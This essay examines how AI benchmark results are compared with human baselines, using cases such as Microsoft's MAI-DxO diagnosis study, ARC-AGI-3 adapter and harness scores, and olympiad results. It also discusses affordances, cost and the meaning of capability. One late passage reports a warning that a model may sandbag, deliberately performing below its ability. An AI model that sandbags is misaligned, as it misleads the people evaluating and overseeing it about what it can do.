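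This was awkward in their own experiment, which tested one-shot learning, or recognising a new kind of object after seeing one example. Participants studied five pictures from each of five classes, then a single picture from a new class, and then sorted six more pictures. The researchers used computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, because participants could have drawn on past experience to sort photographs of ordinary things. They also gave participants blurred reminders of each class, because people forget and a program can store every pixel.

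The 134 participants and a simple image-recognition program scored as follows:

| | People, easy trials | Program, easy trials | People, hard trials | Program, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| New class with one example | 95.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% | 36.7% |

On hard trials, the program won by about 8 points when it had five examples and lost by about 34 when it had one. It poorly handled the imbalance between five examples and one, so we can infer little about better programs from the 34-point loss.

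The researchers gave participants the blurred reminders to make the test fairer, although this made the conditions less alike. Without the reminders, the human score would have partly measured memory, which the researchers were not studying. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders may also have helped too much, because participants could have compared them directly with the new picture.

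The same problem can put machines at a disadvantage. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a review of research on such comparisons, cites a finding by Hu and Frank that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. It also cites researchers who want to borrow from animal research, where a badly chosen task can make a capable animal look stupid. Test designers therefore have to decide which difference to measure and try to neutralise the others, and reasonable people may decide differently.

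### The contest's own rules

An established contest avoids some of that argument because its organisers wrote the rules before anyone considered entering a machine. If a system follows those rules, its developer can fairly say that its score would have won gold or finished second. The contest also provides a large, motivated human sample at no extra cost.

Contest rules exist to keep people from gaining an unfair advantage over other people. The Mathematical Olympiad has no rule against writing 384 proofs of the same problem in parallel, since no student could do it. *Jeopardy!* had a rule against buzzing early, but it wasn't designed for a contestant who could respond to the signal in eight milliseconds. A system can obey every rule and still use resources that the organisers would surely have limited if they had foreseen them. Such a result therefore supports only a narrow claim, such as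 "gold-medal score within contest time", and further evidence is needed to call the system "as good at mathematics as a gold medallist".

### Each side's normal working practice

For a claim about work, the natural comparison is between people doing the job as they usually do it and the AI system as customers would use it. Physicians can consult textbooks and colleagues, programmers can use a search engine, and the AI system gets the tools its maker supplies. The tools don't have to match, because a hospital choosing between two ways of reaching a diagnosis has no reason to care that only one of them uses a library.

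*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this than Microsoft's first study. It compared an AI system alone with clinicians who could search for information and with clinicians who could also use the AI system.

Normal practice is hard to define, however. A village clinic and a teaching hospital practise differently, so a physician's score under "normal" conditions depends partly on which setting the researchers chose. Normal practice also changes over time, as more physicians consult language models. The baseline still works for a hospital deciding what to buy this year, but not for tracking how AI compares with people over a decade.

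### Equal cost

Someone with a fixed budget may want to know which side does more for the same money, and the costs can differ greatly. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of MAI-DxO at about 15 cents per case. Their benchmark sets the price of one physician visit at $300, which would pay for the computing on about 2,000 cases.

The benchmark charges the AI system $300 for a visit whenever it asks about symptoms or an examination, the same as it charges a physician. This makes sense if a person still has to examine the patient. The published cost comparison therefore consists almost entirely of tests and visits, and hardly reflects the cost of the diagnostic reasoning itself.

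A weakness of this standard is that prices change for reasons unrelated to skill. If a company halves its prices, its system can overtake people at equal cost without answering any more questions correctly. The result also depends on which costs the researchers count. A comparison of test costs includes an unnecessary scan but leaves out a missed cancer, which is far more expensive.

### The best human arrangement against the best AI

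An unqualified claim that AI has surpassed human ability requires AI to outperform the best that people can do. In medicine this means specialists, probably in a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare systems like theirs with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams", but leave the question open. They attribute their system's lead to its combination of a generalist's range and a specialist's depth. If they are right, only a group of physicians could have both.

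How much would a group help? Suppose every physician has the same independent chance p of solving a case, and the group always recognises the right answer if one of its members has it. A group of n then solves a share of

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The generalist physicians who had reference textbooks scored 36%, so p = 0.36. On these assumptions, two of them would solve 59% of the cases, three would solve 74%, and four would solve 83%, which is MAI-DxO's score.

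The assumptions are far too generous, though, as FrontierMath illustrates. Its average team solved 19% of the problems. If the eight teams had succeeded and failed independently, they would have solved about 81% of the problems between them (1 − 0.81^8). They actually solved 35%, because they tended to solve the same ones. Physicians with similar training probably miss the same diagnoses too, and discussion can also lead a group to abandon a correct answer. Four generalists pooling their opinions would therefore most likely stay well below 83%.

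Microsoft could check part of this with data it already has. In 2025, its 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or about 14 per case, so it could count the cases that at least one of them solved.

Specialists know things that no number of generalists would, but it isn't obvious how to include them fairly. Assigning the kidney cases to kidney specialists reveals part of the diagnosis. In a hospital, a generalist has to decide whom to ask, and sometimes asks the wrong person. A good test would start with a generalist who can consult specialists, with each consultation adding to the cost of the case.

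This standard also has no fixed upper limit. After a team of five loses, someone can propose a team of ten, or the same five with another week. Researchers can therefore establish only that an AI system beats the best human arrangement tried so far. That arrangement might well do better with an AI assistant, so the organisers have to explicitly prohibit AI if they want a human baseline.

### The diagnosis study under all five

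Microsoft's 2026 results give a clear answer under some of these standards and none under others:

| Standard | Available comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | Neither side has references: 83% against 22% | AI leads by 61 points |
| Contest rules | No independent contest exists | None |
| Normal working practice | AI 83%, generalists with textbooks and the internet 36% | AI leads by 47 points over a generalist working alone |
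| Equal cost | AI 80.9% at $2,241 per case, generalists with references 36% at $4,725 | AI leads at less than half the cost |
| Best against best | No specialists or teams took part | None |

The text-chat interface slightly weakens the first verdict. The benchmark's instructions also can't substitute for contest rules, because Microsoft both wrote them and built the winning system.

The press could choose between these standards without saying so. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, has "up to 3.7 times physicians' accuracy" in its subheading, a figure that comes from the comparison with physicians who had no references. Reuters used the comparison with physicians who did. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams.

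The right baseline therefore depends on how doctors work in a given setting. The comparison behind the 47-point lead is close to the right one for a clinic with one generalist and no one to refer patients to, but there is no suitable comparison yet for a large hospital. The results support only the narrower claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult written cases far better than a lone generalist does, and at lower cost.

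### What a report has to say about its baseline

Readers can use these standards only if they can find out what the AI and the humans each had to work with. Wei and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman performance often rest on baselines that have this problem. Drawing on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation, they developed a framework of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. They condensed it into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines. They have published the review data so others can check their judgments.

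The checklist is also for researchers planning a new baseline. It is probably more useful at that stage, because if they don't write down the time limit or instructions, nobody can reconstruct them years later.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the AI test. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. The 90% figure for experts on Humanity's Last Exam would not meet most of these requirements.

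Cowley and colleagues found similar omissions in well-known results. A 2021 report from Stanford stated that language models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. For some of those tests, the original papers did not report how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much their scores varied. A 2015 claim to have beaten people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. AI Impacts' five ImageNet testers were all members of the group or their friends, so they would not have met that condition.

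Reports are no better about the AI side. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, the results came from a single organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A lead of a few points over people could therefore disappear if someone else ran the model, even if the human baseline were flawless.

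### Testing AI together with people

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the field spends too much effort on contests between a machine and a person. They would rather ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than alone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies build what benchmarks reward, so tests that reward beating people encourage systems that replace workers, which may lower wages and increase inequality. Such tests also give no credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own could make the human–AI team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

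They propose starting with software. Developers would work on real problems from open-source projects under four conditions:

- a person alone
- an AI system alone
- a person and an AI system working together in real time
- a person and an AI system taking turns, for example with the AI drafting and the person revising later

Researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved and how long it took. They would also check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, and whether those people then worked better or worse unaided.

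This design would show how much of a model's skill people manage to use, which most cases in the table can't show. The share may be small, as it was for the physicians who had GPT-4. Evidence on human-AI teams in general is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite one study in which people and AI appraised medical evidence better together than either did alone, and a review that found adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

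Solo comparisons are still needed alongside team tests. An employer deciding whether to replace a team with an agent needs to know how the agent performs alone, and so does anyone worried about what agents might do unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs testing by itself. They suggest cheap solo tests for every model, simulated human partners while developers are refining a design, and real participants when a system is close to release. The simulated partners are the least convincing part of the plan because, as the researchers admit, current ones probably don't reproduce people's fatigue, biases and variety.

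The proposed experiment would also need a precise definition of "a person alone". If developers in that group can use a search engine, many of them will read AI-written answers.

### AI answers in search results, published solutions and expert hours

That problem now affects almost any attempt to give people ordinary tools. Microsoft banned search in 2025 and allowed it for some physicians in 2026. As a compromise, researchers could give physicians an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, without AI summaries or the published cases. Physicians would have less than they normally do, but still most of what "references" meant until recently. Alternatively, researchers could record which pages people open and discard any attempt that relied on AI, much as OpenAI had a second model check its own model's browsing on Humanity's Last Exam. Either way, they should report the date of the test,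 because the meaning of "with a search engine" has changed since 2019.

Published answers cause a less obvious distortion. A person can look them up during the test, and a model can learn them in training. The human scores stay fixed, but each new model has had another chance to train on the solutions, so a comparison that was fair when the researchers made it can later become unfair. Microsoft's 56 newest cases were a good safeguard in 2025, but all of them were public by the time GPT-5.5 came out.

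The best remedy is to test both sides on new questions at the same time, as the olympiads do every summer. Another option is to generate questions. Cowley and colleagues, for example, could produce as many unfamiliar shapes as they liked. But the researcher must also know the right answer to each question, which is easy for a computer-drawn shape and very hard for a rare disease.

Researchers usually justify a weak baseline by citing the expert time a stronger one would take, and this is often reasonable. Experts spent up to 568 hours on their 71 attempts at RE-Bench. Cowley and colleagues could afford 50 responses per trial because their task needed no expertise and they paid roughly $15 an hour, which is too little to hire cardiologists. Even then, money and fatigue limited the number of trials.

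For the diagnosis study, however, the missing comparison may cost less than one would think. Microsoft's physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each of their 764 diagnoses, or about 150 hours altogether. A panel of three physicians, including specialists, could spend a full hour on each of the 56 newest cases in 168 physician-hours, only slightly more than Microsoft has already paid for. If such panels solved 60% of the cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, which is wide but small enough to distinguish a panel from both a lone generalist and MAI-DxO. The specialists would charge more, and it would take some work to find them in every field and bring three busy people together.

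## Whether the results measure capability or differences in affordances

A sceptic can answer almost any report of a crossing by pointing to something the AI system had and the people lacked. Written out in steps, this affordance objection is:

1. A score depends on the test-taker and on the resources that the test-taker could use.
2. The AI system and the people had different resources.
3. So nobody can credit the gap between their scores to the test-taker.

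The first two statements are usually true, but the third doesn't follow from them, because a real difference in resources can have hardly any effect. The objection also needs the premise that the extra resources raised the score enough to explain the gap, which an ablation can test. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, removing the simulated panel lowered GPT-5's score by about 4 points, and the model still led physicians with references by 43 points, so the objection fails there. It does apply to o1-ioi, which fell from gold level to the middle of the field at the informatics olympiad once it had the same cap on submissions as the students.

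Even when an ablation shows a large effect, some of that effect may come from the model's skill in using the tool. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes a side experiment in which the model could run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The code interpreter contained no maze solver and only ran what the model wrote.

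*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) supports the same point with evidence from tests that no longer separate strong models by score. The researchers compared transcripts in pairs to estimate how capable the models were. In some domains, a model's reasoning and its interactions with its tools carried information about its capability, but its messages did not.

But skill with a tool may not be the skill a headline is about. If a model counts 387 million triples by brute force on the AIME, that shows it can program, but shows very little about its number theory. Similarly, ARC Prize treats the maze game result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

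### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 70.3% in another. Each game in the test shows the player a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, without stating any rules or goal. About 500 members of the public played the games before the test's launch. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

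ARC Prize explained the two set-ups in September 2026, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the company's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also condenses long conversations (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much affordances can change a model's score. The official set-up in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. Retaining its reasoning and compacting its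 history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, which people can normally do unaided. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking, so the "aided" score comes from conditions closer to theirs. The match isn't exact, because software can preserve a long chain of reasoning word for word and people forget. Higher spending doesn't explain the adapter's benefit, since GPT-6 Astra's run at the highest reasoning effort cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it.

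Whether GPT-6.2 Astra needs the adapter to reach the human baseline also depends on which human figure one uses. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. That is far below 100% because a perfect score requires matching the median successful player on every level of every game, which is much harder than playing like an ordinary tester. Without the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra loses its perfect score, but its 70.3% is still above the average tester's estimated 48%. The comparison is rough, because the 70.3% comes from ARC Prize's official test, while OpenAI gives the 48% alongside scores on the public games, which were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol.

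The objection is much stronger against another result. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a scaffold in which a model writes each game's mechanics as a program, tests the program against what it has seen, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, with its weights unchanged. For games that scored below 80, the researchers made a second attempt at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The model was below the average tester at 13.3% and 38.3%, but far above at 95.35%. The increase from 38.3% to 95.35% depended on code execution and the second attempts, and nobody has measured how either would affect human scores.

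### Why the shares are not well defined

One might hope to settle the matter by dividing a score, with so many points for the model and so many for its set-up. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show why this often can't work. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in both set-ups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
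| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Going from low effort on the standard set-up to maximum effort with the adapter adds 81.1 points. If we raise the effort first, effort accounts for 45.2 points and the adapter for 35.9. If we add the adapter first, it accounts for 80.5 points and effort for 0.6. Both calculations are correct:

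81.1 = 45.2 + 35.9 = 80.5 + 0.6.

The value of each factor depends on whether the other is already in place, partly because of a ceiling effect, since a model at 98.0% has only 2 points left to gain. Averaging each factor's gain over the two orders in which they can be added would give effort 22.9 points and the adapter 58.2. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the split is a convention rather than a measurement of what each factor contributed.

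In the bottom row, the adapter added 61.5 points even with reasoning turned off, when there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Keeping the rest of the history may therefore have raised the score a lot by itself, although ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

Which model is ahead can depend on the set-up. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. (Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Fable, which still puts it ahead.) In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. The list doesn't include the set-up, but its scores for Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too.

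The same list puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July in one column with GPT-6's 99.95% from September, an apparent gain of 92 points in eight weeks. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain would be about 55 points, assuming the standard set-up didn't change over the summer. That is still a very large gain, but the other 37 points come from comparing different set-ups.

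Comparisons with people have the same problem, as in the invented data-analysis test in the first section. This weakens both the affordance objection and the headlines it targets. A sceptic who says that "most" of a lead came from the tool has assumed an order of subtraction, and so has a company that credits the whole lead to its model. The differences between named pairs of scores are still good evidence.

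### Treating the whole system as the unit

Some people reject the attempt to separate the model from its resources. They think the whole system should be evaluated, because that is what customers use. OpenAI similarly argues that tests measure settings, scaffolding and prompts along with the model, and it recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. This is a strong argument if the reader wants to know what the product can do, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official test was a poor guide to how the model would play a long game in one of those products.

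The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores both with and without those settings, which seems right, since nobody had to decide which was the model's true score.

The main objection to the whole-system view is that a person with tools is also a system. If an AI system should be evaluated as a whole because that is how it is deployed, the same reasoning applies to people. Comparing an AI system as sold with a person without any tools applies that reasoning only to the AI. Supporters of the whole-system view should therefore want H1, the score of people with tools, more than anyone else does.

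A defender could reply that retained reasoning is a permanent part of the product, whereas a person uses a notebook only for certain tasks. This is fair for the adapter but less convincing for a code sandbox or a panel of simulated doctors, because someone chose those for the task, just as a person chooses to use a notebook.

The view also requires deciding what counts as part of the system, and there is no obvious answer. Zeng and colleagues built Schema around their idea that a model should treat a game the way a physicist treats nature, so some of the 95.35% is due to their insight about how to play. OpenAI's engineers also designed o1-ioi's selection procedure by hand. A customer who buys the finished system has no reason to care about this, but someone asking how capable the model is should, because a student whose coach had supplied the method would not get full credit either.

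These disagreements matter most for the largest claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, which came from the adapter. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the standard set-up, deciding for itself what to write down. But when it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

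### Whether trained knowledge is a reference book

The affordance objection is hardest to apply when the model has no tools. Microsoft's diagnosis system had no search engine, but training had left much of the medical literature in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The physicians had no references and relied on memory. Readers will disagree about whether both sides were working from memory or the model in effect had a medical library.

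Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary since *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed an idea now called the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it plays a role we would readily call thinking if it took place in the head. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up where the museum is, while Inga remembers. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

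Clark and Chalmers attach conditions to counting the entries in Otto's notebook as his beliefs. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its entries without checking. He also wrote them down because he had accepted them at the time, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was essential.

A model's weights meet the conditions about access more easily than Otto's notebook does, because they are present whenever the model runs and using them requires no separate lookup. They fit the condition about past acceptance poorly, since a model doesn't normally decide whether to believe a text before training on it. On the whole, though, the weights count as the model's memory under the parity principle.

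That helps the AI side less than it may seem, because the same principle can make a reference work part of a physician. If she has checked doses in the same app many times a day for years and never doubts it, banning the app would be like giving her temporary amnesia. A textbook she opens once a year for an unusual case doesn't qualify, and Clark and Chalmers thought the internet of 1998 would fail their conditions for most people. Under the principle, whether a resource counts as part of someone depends on how they use it, whereas test rules usually treat anything outside the body as separate from the person.

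Critics of the parity principle want a narrower notion of memory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), object that being closely connected to a thinking system doesn't make something part of it, and that the marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean. Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) points to features of human memory that notebooks lack, such as new learning interfering with old and people remembering words better if they came up with them. Clark replies that these details shouldn't decide what counts as memory, because a Martian whose memory worked differently would still have a memory.

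A neural network is closer to a brain than to a notebook by Rupert's standard, because training on new material can damage what it learned before, and because it confuses similar facts and recalls common ones better than rare ones. It is unclear how Adams and Aizawa's standard applies, because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has meaning apart from the people who wrote and read its text. None of these accounts gives a good reason to treat the weights as a reference book that the model consults.

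The more useful difference for a test organiser is that they can provide or remove a textbook but not a model's training, so trained knowledge counts as part of the test-taker. It is therefore accurate to report that a model diagnosed more patients from memory, but this doesn't show that the model *reasons* better, since it may know more. Separating reasoning from knowledge requires questions on which knowledge is of little use. ARC Prize tries to provide these with invented games that rely only on very basic concepts, so access to a library should help neither people nor models much.

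### Performance, competence and instructions

The psychologist Chaz Firestone discusses a different weakness of raw scores in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under particular conditions. For example, a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that researchers routinely allow for this gap in people and should consider doing the same for machines.

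Firestone suggests three ways to compare fairly: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. One example is image-recognition programs that confidently name everyday objects in what look like meaningless patterns. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar restriction, the participants tended to choose the same labels as the machines, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from restricting the programs to a fixed list.

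In an aided crossing, then, the unaided side's low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. That applies to physicians without books, and it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol when it scored 7.8%. The distinction is risky because anyone can claim hidden competence after a bad result by blaming the conditions. To be convincing, they have to name the limit and show what happens without it, as OpenAI did. Giving the physicians references removed one suspected limit but added only 14 points, so anyone defending their competence has to name another limit as well, such as time or the lack of a specialist.

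People also face limits that nobody chose, such as fatigue. Cowley and colleagues note that an algorithm can repeat a task without tiring. ARC Prize's testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and may have played less well by the end.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes necessary mechanisms from sufficient ones. Other researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which pass information backwards through a network, but Funke and colleagues showed that these might not be needed. The same distinction applies to affordances. At the mathematical olympiad, a proof checker and days of computing were enough for DeepMind to score 28 points in 2024, but the 2025 results showed that they weren't necessary. When an aided system passes a human baseline,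 the result shows only that the aid was sufficient, so it can't support the sceptic's claim that AI needs the aid.

Instructions are an affordance too. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Andrew Lampinen, 2022) revisits earlier research which found that people coped better than language models with sentences in which one clause sits inside another. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had to continue the sentences with no examples. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less than the people had received, the models did better than the people and also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start.

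So an "aided" model can have received less help than the people it is compared with. A longer prompt does not by itself make the comparison unfair, and the report should describe the humans' briefing as well as their tools. Lampinen's result also shows a problem with calling a human baseline "unaided" when it included practice and feedback.

### What it is to have a capability

All these arguments use "capability" as though its meaning were settled. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it tried, and they work out what "trying" could mean for a language model. Both reliability and trying depend on a choice of background conditions.

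Take reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives it a simple mathematical form. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a problem is within a model's capability if its chance of a correct answer, within a computing budget, is at least some threshold:

P ≥ δ.

The threshold δ excludes lucky guesses. If δ is one half, the model in the olympiad example, which has a 2% chance of solving a problem, lacks the capability. A system that runs 100 independent copies of the model and always recognises a correct proof has the capability, because its chance of success is 87%. A claim that the threshold was crossed with this kind of aid is therefore true of the system but false of the model working alone, even though "capability" means the same thing in both cases.

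A single overall score can hide this. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items under similar conditions, so one failure or one test's total can't establish whether a system has a capability. GPT-6 Astra's results are stable with the adapter, between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, but range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up. By this definition, we can credit it with playing these games well when it can keep its history, but much less dependably when it works from its own notes.

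A test-taker that doesn't try can fail a task it is able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and about the model's trouble working out what a user wants. Either could lower its score even if it has the capability being tested. This casts less doubt on a score above the human baseline than on a failure to reach it, since a model can't pass a well-made test by not trying.

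Human baselines can also understate capability if testers have little reason to do their best. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It paid its human testers $115 per session plus $5 for each game they completed. This rewarded them for finishing games, but unless the instructions also asked them to use few actions, they had no particular reason to do so. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the testers' action counts would then be weak evidence of how efficiently people *can* play. ARC Prize could test this by paying a new group for each action saved.
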